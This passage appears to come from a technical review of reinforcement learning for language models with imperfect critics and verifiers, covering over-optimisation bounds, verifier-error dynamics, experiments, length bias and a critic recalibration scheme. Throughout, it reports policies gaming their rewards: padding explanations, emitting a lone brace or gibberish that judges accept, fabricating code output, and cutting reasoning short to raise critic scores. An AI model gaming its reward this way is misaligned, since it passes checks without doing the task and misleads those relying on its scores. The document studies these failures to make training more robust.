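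The model may also exaggerate the danger of rare errors, because it makes a response's growth depend only on its score. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) finds that policy gradient training, which includes PPO and GRPO, is barely affected by errors on responses with a low starting probability. A response has to be sampled before it can be reinforced, and a group of eight rollouts contains a response with 1% probability only about 8% of the time. If the policy had a separate adjustable number for each of the three responses, the first policy gradient step would raise the correct response's number about 40 times as much as the overrated one's. This is only partly reassuring, because a language model has no separate number for each response. An error that is rare on one problem may come from a habit, such as asserting a doubtful step with confidence, that appears on thousands of problems,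 each of which can reinforce the habit.

### What a cut-off changes

RFPO turns the critic's score into a reward of 1 or 0. With a cut-off of 0.5, the correct response and the overrated error in the example both receive 1, so the policy no longer has an incentive to favour a response scored 1.0 over one scored 0.9. In the simple model, the two responses gain probability at the same rate and stay in their original ratio of 50 to 1. The plainly wrong response disappears, and accuracy approaches 50/51, or 98%, however long training continues.

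The cut-off also discards information. Suppose the critic had scored the plainly wrong response at 0.55 instead of 0.1. With raw scores, accuracy would still reach 92% at η = 10, because 0.55 is well below 0.9. With a cut-off of 0.5, all three responses would get a reward of 1 and accuracy would never move from 50%. The cut-off protects against errors at the top of the scale but makes it more harmful to score a wrong response just above 0.5.

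Even the 98% figure can't be relied on, because it assumes that responses with equal rewards gain probability at equal rates. In a neural network they often don't, because changing one parameter affects many responses at once.

### When accepted errors crowd out correct responses

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studies how this happens in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) when the reward is 1 or 0. It divides responses into correct responses (G), accepted errors (H) and rejected errors (N). Let p be the probability that the verifier accepts a response, and q the share of accepted responses that are errors. The policy's accuracy is then p(1 − q). Training raises p, but the reward does not depend on q.

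Their model of training is gradient flow, which is gradient ascent with infinitely small steps and no sampling noise. For each group, let v be the gradient of the logarithm of its probability, which is the direction of parameter change that makes the group more likely fastest. The ratio of accepted errors to correct responses, on a logarithmic scale, changes at the rate

(v_H − v_G) · ∇p.

Because the probabilities of the three groups add up to 1, the gradient of p can be written as

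∇p = p(1 − p) · [(v_G − v_N) + q(v_H − v_G)].

Combining the two formulas shows that the share of accepted errors grows exactly when

(v_H − v_G) · (v_G − v_N) + q‖v_H − v_G‖² > 0.

Moya and colleagues call q‖v_H − v_G‖², which is never negative, the hack bias. It creates a feedback loop. Accepted errors contribute to the update in proportion to their share of accepted responses, so a larger share makes training push harder toward them, which can enlarge the share again.

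The other term, (v_H − v_G) · (v_G − v_N), is the correctness-to-hack leakage. It is positive if the parameter changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over correct responses. When it is negative, it opposes the hack bias. Leakage depends on what the policy's responses have in common, so you can't determine its sign from the critic's accuracy alone.

Suppose first that each group contains one response and the policy has a separate adjustable number for each. The leakage is then −1 and the hack bias is 2q, so errors' share of accepted responses grows only if it is already above one half. Easy problems are therefore better protected than hard ones. Suppose the critic accepts every correct response and 10% of incorrect ones, on easy and hard problems alike. If the policy solves a problem half the time, 50% of its responses are correct and accepted,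 and 5% are incorrect and accepted. Errors make up 9% of accepted responses, and training shrinks that share. If the policy solves a problem only 5% of the time, 5% of its responses are correct and accepted, and 9.5% are incorrect and accepted. Errors then make up 66% of accepted responses, and training increases that share.

Now suppose the policy has only one parameter, which controls how confident its writing sounds. Rejected responses contain no confident language, correct ones contain one unit and accepted errors contain two. The leakage is +1 and the hack bias is q, so the share of accepted errors grows however small it is. Starting from the earlier mixture of 50% correct, 49% rejected and 1% accepted errors, accuracy rises to 78% while acceptance rises to 89%. Accuracy then falls back to about 50% by the time acceptance reaches 99%. The cut-off was supposed to guarantee 98% accuracy,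 but it can't if training can adjust only confidence. A real language model has billions of parameters and presumably lies somewhere between these two cases.

A growing share of errors doesn't always mean falling accuracy, because acceptance is rising too. Moya and colleagues show that accuracy falls when

p · dq/dt > (1 − q) · dp/dt,

which compares the correct responses lost to the changing mixture with those gained from higher acceptance. If acceptance goes from 60% to 70% while the share of errors goes from 10% to 25%, for instance, accuracy slips from 54% to 52.5%.

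In a small simulated decision task, the change in accuracy depended on the initial share of errors among accepted responses. Accuracy rose throughout the run when that share was 10%, rose and then fell when it was 30%, and fell from the start when it was 50%.

Moya and colleagues also used GRPO to train a language model with half a billion parameters to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint in which only those two digits were right. After 20 rounds, the verifier accepted 99.4% of responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. The error was very easy to find because the model only had to copy the hint, and its earlier fine-tuning had included equal numbers of correct responses and incorrect responses that the verifier accepted. The experiment demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't indicate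 how often a critic trained on mathematics would fail this badly.

The growth condition assumes that the verifier and the set of problems stay fixed, that the reward is 1 or 0, and that the verifier accepts every correct response. It describes the direction of change only at the current policy, and the gradients can change as training proceeds. RFPO's frozen critic and its cut-off fit the first two assumptions. Its critic does reject some correct responses, but the formula still describes the balance between accepted errors and accepted correct responses. PPO departs further from the condition because its updates are finite, clipped and noisy, so the results hold only approximately. Moya and colleagues also prove that it is impossible to tell which case applies from rewards and training records without some true labels.

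### Why a good test score does not limit the damage

The critic in the three-response example would do very well on a test set drawn from the starting policy. It ranks a correct response above an incorrect one in 98% of pairs, and with a cut-off of 0.5 it classifies 99% of responses correctly. Its mean squared error is 0.02. On responses from the policy at η = 60, the same critic misclassifies 89%, and its mean squared error is 0.89.

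The step from one figure to the other has a mathematical limit. Write e(y) for the critic's error on a response. Its average size under a trained policy π is the average, under the starting policy π0, of |e| multiplied by the ratio π/π0. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

E_π[|e|] ≤ √(C · E_π0[e²]), where C = E_π[π/π0].

Here E_π0[e²] is the mean squared error that a test set estimates, and C measures how much training has raised the probability of the responses the policy now produces most often. C is 1 if the policy hasn't changed. In the example, C is 2.0 at η = 7, so the bound usefully limits the average error to 0.20. At η = 60, C is 79 and the bound is 1.26, which is uninformative because no error in the example exceeds 1. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) derives a bound with the same two quantities and describes the measure of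 policy change as an amplification factor.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that the damage can occur, which an upper bound alone doesn't prove. The paper measures regret, the true reward a method loses compared with a good alternative policy. It proves that any method that relies on an imperfect reward model will, in some cases, have a regret of at least ¼√(C · ε²), where C is now calculated for the good policy and ε² is the reward model's mean squared error on the starting policy's responses. With ε² = 0.01, this lower bound is 0.1 if C is 16 and 0.5 if C is 400. It concerns the worst case, and many reward models with the same test error would do much better.

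For best-of-n, Huang and colleagues found that regret can grow in proportion to √(n · ε²), ignoring logarithmic factors. Quadrupling the number of responses, n, can therefore double the regret even if the critic's error, ε, stays the same. In their construction, the critic errs on responses so improbable that the policy is unlikely to sample one unless n is large.

Such errors are also hard to find by testing. Gui and colleagues point out that at n = 64, half of the responses that best-of-n selects come from roughly the top 1% of scores. They prove that if two critics differ only in the top fraction δ of their scores, the resulting accuracies can differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)^n. For a flaw that affects one response in a thousand, this limit is 0.8 percentage points at n = 8 and 63 points at n = 1,000. A sample of 512 labelled responses, the number RFPO uses, would have a 60% chance of containing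 no example of the flaw.

Test accuracy still has some predictive value. Gui and colleagues tested 13 learned reward models on five tasks, with up to 32 responses per problem. In 6 of the 65 model-task combinations, all in programming, the responses with the top eighth of scores were less accurate than the average response. The models' ordinary ranking accuracy was almost as good as a measure based on the top scores at predicting where choosing from fewer responses would help (AUC 0.972 against 0.983). However, in one of their simulations, more selection lowered the true reward even though the score ranked 83% of pairs correctly. They also warn that a curve that rises up to 32 responses may not keep rising.

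In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested whether more accurate reward models give better results in training as well as in selection. They built ten reward models by flipping different fractions of the training labels, then treated each in turn as the true reward while optimising policies against the others. A reward model's accuracy had a correlation of 0.75 with the share of the possible improvement achieved by best-of-n selection, but only 0.64 with the share achieved by PPO training without a KL penalty. Policies trained against equally accurate models sometimes had quite different true rewards.

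Part of the variation may come from how closely the reward model's scores are spaced rather than from overrated responses. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that even when a reward model ranks every response perfectly, the policy can improve arbitrarily slowly if the scores are too close together. In the covariance formula, scores of 0.501 for correct responses and 0.500 for incorrect ones have almost no covariance with the true reward, so a given amount of optimisation barely changes the policy. A less accurate reward model with more widely spread scores can produce faster progress, at least until the policy begins to exploit the model's errors.

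Wen and colleagues also varied which responses went into the test set. Accuracy was most informative for best-of-n when the test compared middling responses with poor ones, and for PPO when it compared the best responses with middling ones. PPO probably differs because it optimises more aggressively, so the policy's responses end up near the top of the range.

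## What experiments with learned and faulty rewards show

### Reward models trained to imitate a larger one

Measuring over-optimisation requires the true reward of every response the policy generates, and human judgements are too expensive for that. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton instead treated the scores of a six-billion-parameter "gold" reward model as the true reward. They used the gold model to compare 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the results. They optimised a policy against each proxy and recorded both the proxy's score and the gold model's score.

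The gold score rose at first and later fell, even though the proxy's score was still climbing. Two formulas fitted it well:

best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gold score relative to the starting policy's average, and d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. α sets how fast R would rise with d without over-optimisation, and β sets how strongly over-optimisation reduces R. The second formula doesn't hold very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

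The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β, where the score is α²/4β. With the made-up values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the score peaks at 1 when d = 2, which corresponds to choosing from about 147 responses. The score returns to 0 at d = 4, which takes about 24 million responses. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), so a small change in β can move the peak a long way. If α is 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from a divergence (d²) of 7.4 to one of 20.

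Gao, Schulman and Hilton chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 responses, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Under reinforcement learning, α was about the same for every size of proxy reward model, while β fell smoothly as the proxy grew. A larger proxy therefore gave much the same early improvement, but the policy could train for longer before the true reward declined. With fewer than about 2,000 labelled comparisons, proxies of every size performed close to chance. Above that number, more comparisons also helped.

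A larger policy did not exploit the proxy sooner. A policy with six billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, because it started better, but both peaked at almost the same divergence. The comparison covered only two sizes, however, and some later experiments suggest that a policy's ability matters. Reinforcement learning also diverged far more than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a divergence that is safe for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for the other.

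The two coefficients roughly match two kinds of error. Independent noise in the proxy lowers α, while β probably reflects the proxy's errors on responses unlike any in its training data.

The gold model was a neural network of the same type as its proxies, so it may have made some of the same errors. More recent experiments compare the learned reward with reference answers, executed programs or an exact calculation. In some of their runs, the true reward levels off, or collapses within a few dozen steps, instead of rising and then falling smoothly. The formulas also let the true reward fall without limit, but accuracy can't go below zero. The formulas are therefore a poor way to predict when a policy trained against a critic will start to get worse.

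### Judges that did well on static tests

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, studied judges that are given the reference answer to a mathematics problem and only have to decide whether the policy's answer is equivalent, which is much easier than a critic's task. Rule-based verifiers almost never accept a wrong answer, but they can reject "45°" when the reference answer is π/4. Huang and colleagues therefore had a language model recheck the answers that the rules rejected. A policy trained with the rules and an off-the-shelf judge of 1.5 billion parameters averaged 57.3% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0% for a policy trained with the rules alone.

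They then fine-tuned this judge on about 20,000 examples of good verdicts. On answers that the rules had rejected, its precision (the share of accepted answers that were right) rose from 0.68 to 0.73, and its recall (the share of right answers that it accepted) rose from 0.49 to 0.62. Despite these gains, it worked less well as a reward. After about 450 training steps, the reward surged while the accuracy estimated by GPT-4o fell steeply. The policy had learned to output a lone opening brace or a long stretch of meaningless text, which the judge accepted as equivalent to the reference answer. The best saved policy averaged 55.6%, and later ones collapsed.

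The same judge failed on two other datasets. On a second set of mathematics problems, the reward and GPT-4o's estimate diverged at about step 400. On general science questions, they diverged at about step 200. After training on those questions, the policy scored 35.9% on a graduate-level science test, slightly below its 36.4% before training.

To test how easily judges could be fooled, Huang and colleagues tried 13 kinds of nonsensical or manipulative answers on 471 problems. Fine-tuning had made their judge more likely to accept empty symbols such as the brace (29.5% of the time, up from 23.6%) but less likely to accept gibberish (10.6%, down from 20.8%). The original judge was vulnerable to both tricks, yet the policy trained against it never used them. Huang and colleagues suggest that the policy was not strong enough to find the weakness. If so, a training run in which the policy never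 fools the judge is only weak evidence that the judge is sound, because a stronger policy or a longer run might fool it.

Another fine-tuned judge, xVerify, was much harder to fool. It gives its verdict directly, whereas the judge that failed wrote out its reasoning first. The most successful of the main attacks fooled the three-billion-parameter version only 1.1% of the time. When this version supplied the reward, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's estimate, and there was no late collapse. Huang and colleagues argue that a manipulative answer can steer a judge's written reasoning, which a direct classifier doesn't produce. A critic also produces its score directly, so this result is encouraging. But it comes from a single run, and xVerify had a reference answer to compare with.

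Process reward models show a similar mismatch between tests and training. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) built two of them from the same language model and the same set of worked solutions. The supervised one learned from human labels marking the first wrong step. The unsupervised one learned from the probabilities the language model itself gave to the labels "correct" and "incorrect" after each step when judging several solutions together. The two were equally good at choosing the best of eight solutions, with an average accuracy of 60.0% for the supervised model and 60.1% for the unsupervised one.

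The supervised and unsupervised scorers performed very differently as rewards. With the supervised scorer, training collapsed in fewer than 50 steps for a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model and after several hundred steps for a 1.5-billion-parameter version. With the unsupervised scorer, both models finished training without any sign of reward hacking, and the smaller one was about four points more accurate than a policy trained on true labels. However, a third policy, a general-purpose model, learned to exploit both scorers before the end of training, in qualitatively different ways.

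Gadetsky and colleagues have not fully explained why the unsupervised scorer was more robust. For runs that collapsed, they report the accuracy of the last saved policy before the hacking began. Someone training on unlabelled problems would have no accuracy curve to help them choose that policy.

### An exactly computable true reward

In all these experiments, the measure of truth could itself be wrong. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by using a task whose true reward a program can calculate. A set of access rules, called a gate, allows or blocks an AI agent's action based on ten features, such as the tool, the agent's authorisation level and any earlier violations. The language model has to explain a decision by citing the features that caused it. There are only 124,416 possible combinations of feature values, so the program can check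 all of them and find every smallest set of features that settles the decision by itself.

The true reward is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of cited features that were relevant) and recall (the share of a smallest sufficient set that the explanation cited). Suppose three features determine a decision and the model cites those three plus five irrelevant ones. Recall is 1 but precision is 3/8, so the reward is 0.55. An easier test, the "sufficiency" reward, checks only whether the cited features are enough to determine the decision, so it would give this padded explanation full marks.

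Arunkumar and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter model for 150 steps against the exact reward and against several flawed ones. They first measured how often each flawed reward gave the worse of two explanations the higher score. The final column gives the true reward on gates the model had not seen. Where there are two figures, they come from separate runs. The true reward before this training was 0.731.

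| Reward used in training | Ranking error before training | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact reward | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Correct decision only | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| 5% of features misread at random | 0.043 | 0.821 |
| 15% of features misread at random | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| 30% of features misread at random | 0.308 | 0.641 |
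| One access rule missing | 0.023–0.042 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Similar features treated as one | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Language-model judge | 0.090 (on the training gates) | 0.865 |

In its first run, the sufficiency reward finished at 0.940 while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The policy had learned to pad its explanations, and the average number of features it cited rose from 6.0 to 7.5. Rewarding only the correct decision also failed, because nearly every response already had the right decision. All the responses in a group therefore earned the same reward, and the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps.

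Errors that mostly preserved the ranking did little or no harm. When the verifier was missing one access rule, it could score an explanation wrongly and still rank it correctly against the others. A group baseline removes any error that raises or lowers all the scores equally, so the policy learns mostly from the ranking.

When 15% or more of features were misread at random, the policy ended up worse than it started. Arunkumar and colleagues describe this effect as dilution, which understates it. The final true reward was about the same as under the sufficiency reward, but the scores visible during training were low with the noisy reward and near-perfect with the sufficiency reward.

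They also conclude that optimistic rewards, which overrate explanations on average, do more damage than pessimistic ones. For the same amount of ranking error reaching the policy, optimistic rewards did 2.3 times as much damage. This comparison depends on an adjustment for steps that taught the policy nothing. Without it, the optimistic recall-only reward did slightly less damage than 15% misreading, which had a similar ranking error. But half of the recall-only run's steps taught the policy nothing, so it did its damage in half as many updates.

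They repeated the work with different software and models. The sufficiency reward did damage in all ten new runs, and the damage exceeded two standard errors in seven. True reward fell by 0.017 to 0.096, compared with about 0.22 in the original runs, and they could not find the reason for the smaller drop. The ratio of optimistic to pessimistic damage was 3.2, with an uncertainty interval from 1.0 to 10.5. In one comparison, giving a model more preliminary training increased the damage from 0.017 to 0.087. This suggests that a policy has to be fairly competent before it can exploit a flawed reward.

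### The case for tolerating errors

The argument that rewards can be quite inaccurate starts with random mistakes. If a verifier flips each verdict with probability ε, a response whose true reward is r has an average reward of

(1 − 2ε)r + ε.

Correct responses still get higher rewards on average than incorrect ones, as long as ε is below one half. Shifting all the rewards by a constant or rescaling them doesn't change GRPO's advantages. Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, argues that this leaves only the extra variance from the flips, which averages out over many responses. The cancellation isn't exact within a single group, because flipping one verdict out of eight changes which responses are marked correct.

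Hou tested the argument on grade-school word problems from GSM8K with a one-billion-parameter model. Eighty steps of training with a correct verifier raised accuracy from 18.3% to 44.4%. When the verifier flipped 10% of its verdicts, one run kept 91% of this improvement and another kept 106%. With 30% flipped, two runs kept 61% and 83% on a separate set of questions. With a reward that checked only the format of the answer, the policy produced the right format 97% of the time but kept only 30% and 16% of the improvement in accuracy.

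The same random mistakes hurt best-of-n selection more than training. Choosing from 32 responses with a perfect verifier gave 77.2% accuracy, but flipping 10% of the verdicts lowered that to 53.1%. Best-of-n makes one choice per problem, so a single wrong verdict can decide the answer, whereas training combines thousands of verdicts, and random mistakes tend to cancel.

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) found similar tolerance in programming. They trained an eight-billion-parameter model on 374 short Python problems and sometimes reversed every test result for a group of responses. With reversals in up to 20% of groups, the average score stayed within one percentage point of training without reversals. At 30% the loss was about two points, and at 40% performance dropped sharply. These estimates are fairly uncertain, as the 95% interval at 20% includes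 a loss of 2.9 points.

However, reversing the rewards for a whole group is an unusually mild kind of noise. In the 17 × 24 example, the two correct responses had advantages of +1.73 and the six wrong ones −0.58. Reversing all the rewards makes these −1.73 and +0.58. If this happens 20% of the time, the average advantages are +1.04 and −0.35, so the policy still moves in the right direction, but more slowly. Reversing rewards for individual responses changes which ones score best within the group. At a noise rate of 10%, this lowered the best validation score to 0.864, compared with 0.891 for whole-group reversals and 0.900 for normal training.

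The strongest evidence that training tolerates faulty rewards comes from experiments with real judges. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) used more than 11,000 GPU-hours to train models on medical, legal and financial questions, with language-model judges scoring each response against a list of criteria. Three leading models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, then evaluated the trained policies. Because the errors came from the judges, they presumably included the kind of consistent bias that artificial noise leaves out.

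Policies trained with an inexpensive judge, Gemma 4 26B, scored on average only one point below the best result for each task and captured 95% of the available improvement. Its grading cost 98.8% less than the reference judges'. Plesner and colleagues chose Gemma after seeing the results, so someone picking a judge in advance should expect to do somewhat worse. Picking the cheapest judge that met a minimum standard of agreement captured 82% of the improvement on average, but only 46% on the full medical test.

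Some runs in that study nevertheless support the opposite conclusion. On the harder medical questions, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B agreed with the reference judges about equally well, with F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of about 0.76. Training with Gemma as the judge produced one of the best policies, while a Qwen3 8B policy trained with itself as the judge finished below its starting level. Very high or very low agreement with a better judge is informative, but these two scores were too close to predict which judge would produce the better policy.

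### Errors that follow a pattern

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random verifier mistakes with systematic ones, which depend on something in the response. They trained two models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Both models began at about 20% accuracy and reached about 90% with a perfect verifier. Random mistakes delayed learning but had little effect on final accuracy, which is consistent with the studies of flipped verdicts.

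Systematically rejecting correct answers also delayed learning but did not prevent it. In an extreme case, the verifier rejected every response written in English. One model learned to answer in Chinese, and the other inserted repetitive words that fooled the language detector. Both could then learn arithmetic as usual.

Systematic acceptance of wrong answers had more lasting effects. When the verifier accepted any answer close to the right one, it accepted nearly all wrong answers by about step 50. Almost every response then earned full reward, so the reward no longer favoured more precise answers and accuracy levelled off. In other runs, the verifier accepted any response that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the policy put it at the start and still did mostly correct arithmetic, so accuracy again levelled off. When the word was "python", the policy began writing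 code that it couldn't run and inventing the output, and accuracy fell almost to zero.

To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues calculate a conditional advantage for each trigger, which is the average advantage that the responses containing it would have had under a perfect verifier. In the 17 × 24 example, a word that appeared in both correct responses and one wrong one would have a conditional advantage of (1.73 + 1.73 − 0.58)/3 = 0.96, while a word that appeared only in wrong responses would have one of −0.58.

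Training tended to collapse when a trigger with a negative conditional advantage was common at the start, but a trigger of this kind that started out rare usually disappeared before it could do harm. Triggers with a positive conditional advantage tended to produce a plateau, and even rare ones could spread because the policy learned them along with correct behaviour. This resembles the leakage that Moya and colleagues describe, where learning to be correct also makes some accepted errors more likely.

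The overall error rate poorly predicted the outcome. In one experiment, the verifier accepted answers within a certain distance above or below the correct one. Egashira and colleagues then removed half of this range, so that it accepted errors in only one direction. The new verifier initially made fewer mistakes but led to worse policies, probably because it consistently pushed them to overestimate or underestimate.

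Plesner and colleagues saw a similar contrast in their programming experiments when they replaced the real tests with a language model that predicted the results. The policy's best score was 0.871 with a judge of 30 billion parameters. With a four-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 0.704 early in training and then declined, while the reward from the judge kept rising. Both judges correctly labelled more than 90% of the test passes, but the smaller one also labelled more failures as passes.

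### Why the results disagree

The results differ mostly because some experiments had random errors and others had systematic ones. In the experiments with flipped verdicts, the researchers drew new errors each time, so the policy had no pattern to learn. A frozen critic always gives the same response the same score, so the policy can learn to exploit its errors. Tolerance of random flips is therefore weak evidence about how safe a frozen critic is.

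Not every fixed error is dangerous. Egashira and colleagues also tested a systematic pattern of false acceptances that was practically impossible for the policy to exploit, and it only delayed learning. Fixed errors become dangerous when the overrated responses share a feature that the policy can learn to produce, such as extra citations or a lone brace. With a real critic, no one knows in advance what those features are.

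Optimistic and pessimistic errors do different kinds of damage. Training moves the policy toward overrated responses, and the damage can continue for as long as training does. The policy can often learn to avoid false rejections, but not when they depend on something outside its control. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, rule-based verifiers that rejected too many right answers lowered scores by 2.3 points in mathematics and 3.6 in general science. The loss persisted with more training, perhaps because some questions require answers in forms that the rules can't match.

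A reward model that scores too generously only matters if it overrates some answers more than others. In the exact-reward experiment, the language-model judge gave the policy's early explanations an average score of 0.884, when their true reward was 0.731. Arunkumar and colleagues expected the policy to exploit this overscoring, but the judge ranked explanations well and did no measurable harm.

Training length explains less. The runs in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* lasted about 100 steps, and the mathematical verifiers failed only after 200 to 450 steps. If Huang and colleagues had stopped at step 100, their fine-tuned judge would have looked safe. But short runs don't reliably prevent failure. The supervised process reward model failed in under 50 steps with one policy, and the arithmetic verifier was accepting nearly every wrong answer by step 50.

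The success of the inexpensive judges is the hardest result to reconcile with the others. The most likely explanation is that they ranked responses well enough despite their mistakes, as the language-model judge did in the exact-reward experiment. Another possibility is that the three reference judges share some biases with the cheaper ones, in which case the policies could have exploited those biases without losing points. Plesner and colleagues can't rule this out because they did not specifically test for exploitable biases or repeat their runs with controlled random seeds.

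### Learning only from rejected responses

If false acceptances cause the most lasting damage, one option is to stop reinforcing accepted responses. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for verifiers whose rejections are more trustworthy than their acceptances. For example, a program that fails a test is certainly wrong, but one that passes a few tests may still contain errors.

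They measured this imbalance before training two models, with four and eight billion parameters. On three programming benchmarks, every response that failed the public tests was wrong, but so were 20% to 67% of those that passed. When a model checked its own solutions to olympiad mathematics problems, about 96% of its rejections were justified, but nearly half of the solutions it accepted were wrong. It rejected only 9% to 13% of the wrong solutions.

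Their method, NOPO, makes rejected responses less likely and gives accepted ones no direct reward. For each rejected response, it uses the loss

(2/β) · log(1 + e^(βΔ)), where Δ = log π(y) − log π_ref(y).

Here π(y) is the response's current probability, π_ref(y) is its probability under a fixed reference policy, and β controls how quickly the pressure fades. This β is unrelated to the one in the over-optimisation curves. If β is 1, a response that has become ten times less likely than under the reference policy gets only 18% of the pressure it got when the two probabilities were equal. This keeps training from endlessly lowering the probability of responses that the policy has already almost stopped producing.

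NOPO also multiplies each group's loss by the share of its responses that the verifier accepted. If the verifier accepted two out of eight, the weight is 0.25. If it accepted none, the group has no effect, because making one failure less likely might just make another more likely.

Xu and colleagues compared methods by the share of problems that a policy solved at least once in 16 attempts. Averaged over five benchmarks, NOPO raised this from 46.9% to 52.9% for the smaller model and from 44.9% to 52.1% for the larger one, while GRPO reached 48.9% and 48.3%. GRPO was slightly better in one case, the larger model on olympiad mathematics. The measure may favour NOPO, because varied answers improve the chance of solving a problem at least once in 16 attempts, and reinforcing accepted responses tends to make answers more alike.

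A frozen critic could be used in the same way if its low scores were reliable. The trainer could set a low cut-off and discourage only the responses that score below it, though Xu and colleagues didn't test a critic. But when rejected responses become less likely, the probability they lose goes to the others, including wrong answers that the critic overrates. NOPO doesn't reward those errors directly, but it can't reduce them either. If the policy learned to write only responses that the critic accepted, NOPO would have nothing left to train on.

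## Length bias and the recalibration of a frozen critic

In RFPO, the critic was biased against long responses, and the policy could easily change response length. Li and colleagues sorted 16,384 responses by length and found that the critic's average score fell from 0.88 for the shortest tenth to 0.13 for responses that hit the token limit. Much of this fall was justified, because accuracy also fell, from 92% to 14%. But scores fell with length even when the outcome was the same. Correct responses averaged 0.92 when they were short and 0.61 when they came close to the limit, while incorrect ones dropped from 0.37 to 0.17. With the problem and outcome held fixed, the correlation between length and score was −0.43.

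A policy can shorten its responses without making them more correct. When Li and colleagues used the critic's raw score as the reward, responses became 73% shorter within 100 steps and validation accuracy fell by 17 points. By step 230, accuracy had fallen by 32 points. Meanwhile, the gap by which the critic's average score exceeded the true accuracy grew from 0.19 to 0.70. The policy had essentially stopped reasoning. This run used an earlier policy and critic and a limit of 8,192 tokens, and its critic already scored responses too high at the start, so the size of the collapse may differ with the final critic. The direction does carry over, since another run on the raw score with the final policy and critic shortened responses by 35% in 87 steps.

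### Why a calibrated critic can have a length bias

A perfectly calibrated critic could also show the trend within each outcome that Li and colleagues call a bias. Suppose a critic's only input is the length of a response, and that short responses are right 90% of the time and long ones 20% of the time. It correctly scores them 0.9 and 0.2. Among the correct responses alone, the short ones still score 0.9 and the long ones 0.2. Any critic that uses length as evidence and can't determine correctness with certainty will produce a similar trend. This becomes a problem when the policy changes the length of its responses. If it cuts a failing attempt short, this critic's score rises from 0.2 to 0.9 even though the attempt is still wrong.

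Length is evidence of correctness. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) compares attempts at the same question by several reasoning models. Choosing the attempt with the shortest reasoning, instead of a random one, raised average accuracy on mathematics by 2.2 to 15.7 percentage points, and choosing the longest lowered accuracy by 5.4 to 18.8 points across all the benchmarks. But *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) finds that very brief responses often lack the reasoning they need, so accuracy is highest at some intermediate length. A good correction would stop the policy from raising its reward by changing the length of its responses, but keep the information that length gives about correctness.

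### Offsets and a cut-off

RFPO's reward is

r̂ = 1[v − b(ℓ) > τ],

which is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Here v is the critic's score after the last token, b(ℓ) is an offset for responses of length ℓ, and τ is the cut-off. Li and colleagues fitted the offsets and the cut-off once, on 512 labelled rollouts from the starting policy, of which 53.5% were correct.

The rollouts are divided into ten groups by length, and each group has its own offset. The offset is the mean of two differences: the average score of the group's correct responses minus the average for all correct responses, and the same difference for incorrect responses. Suppose correct responses average 0.85 overall but 0.70 in one group of long responses, and incorrect ones average 0.20 overall but 0.15 in that group. The differences are −0.15 and −0.05, so the offset is −0.10, and subtracting it raises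 every score in the group by 0.10. Correct responses in the group now average 0.80 and incorrect ones 0.25, so the gap between them is still 0.55.

Fitting the offsets within each outcome preserves the useful part of the length trend. Long responses still have a lower average score after the correction because more of them are incorrect.

In the example, correct responses needed to rise by 0.15 and incorrect ones by 0.05, so a single offset of 0.10 corrects the first too little and the second too much. In practice, too, longer correct responses still scored lower after the correction (a correlation of −0.26, compared with −0.58 before), while longer incorrect responses now scored higher (+0.22, compared with −0.32). The correction also made the critic worse at ranking, with overall AUC falling from 0.959 to 0.941.

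The offsets also have two less obvious flaws. They pool responses to different problems, and long correct responses tend to come from harder problems, on which a critic has good reason to be less confident, so the offsets remove some information about difficulty. The sample is also small at the extremes of length. Each group holds about 51 rollouts, so if 92% of the shortest ones are correct, the average for incorrect responses in that group is based on about four rollouts.

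Li and colleagues chose the cut-off τ so that the share of corrected scores above it equalled the share of responses that were truly correct. This gave τ = 0.5215, and the resulting reward agreed with the verifier on 93.4% of the sample. Because the rule accepts as many responses as are correct, it must accept as many wrong responses as it rejects right ones. It disagreed with the verifier on about 34 of the 512 rollouts, or about 17 of each kind. Roughly 6% of the responses it rewarded were therefore wrong. That figure is probably a little low, since it comes from the rollouts used for the fitting.

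A cut-off fitted to one critic can't be reused for another, even a slightly later version of the same one. Between steps 200 and 300 of the critic's training, its average overall AUC rose from 0.923 to 0.930. But with the cut-off held at 0.5215 and no length correction, the share of accepted responses that were correct fell from 80% to 54%, because the newer critic's scores were on a different scale.

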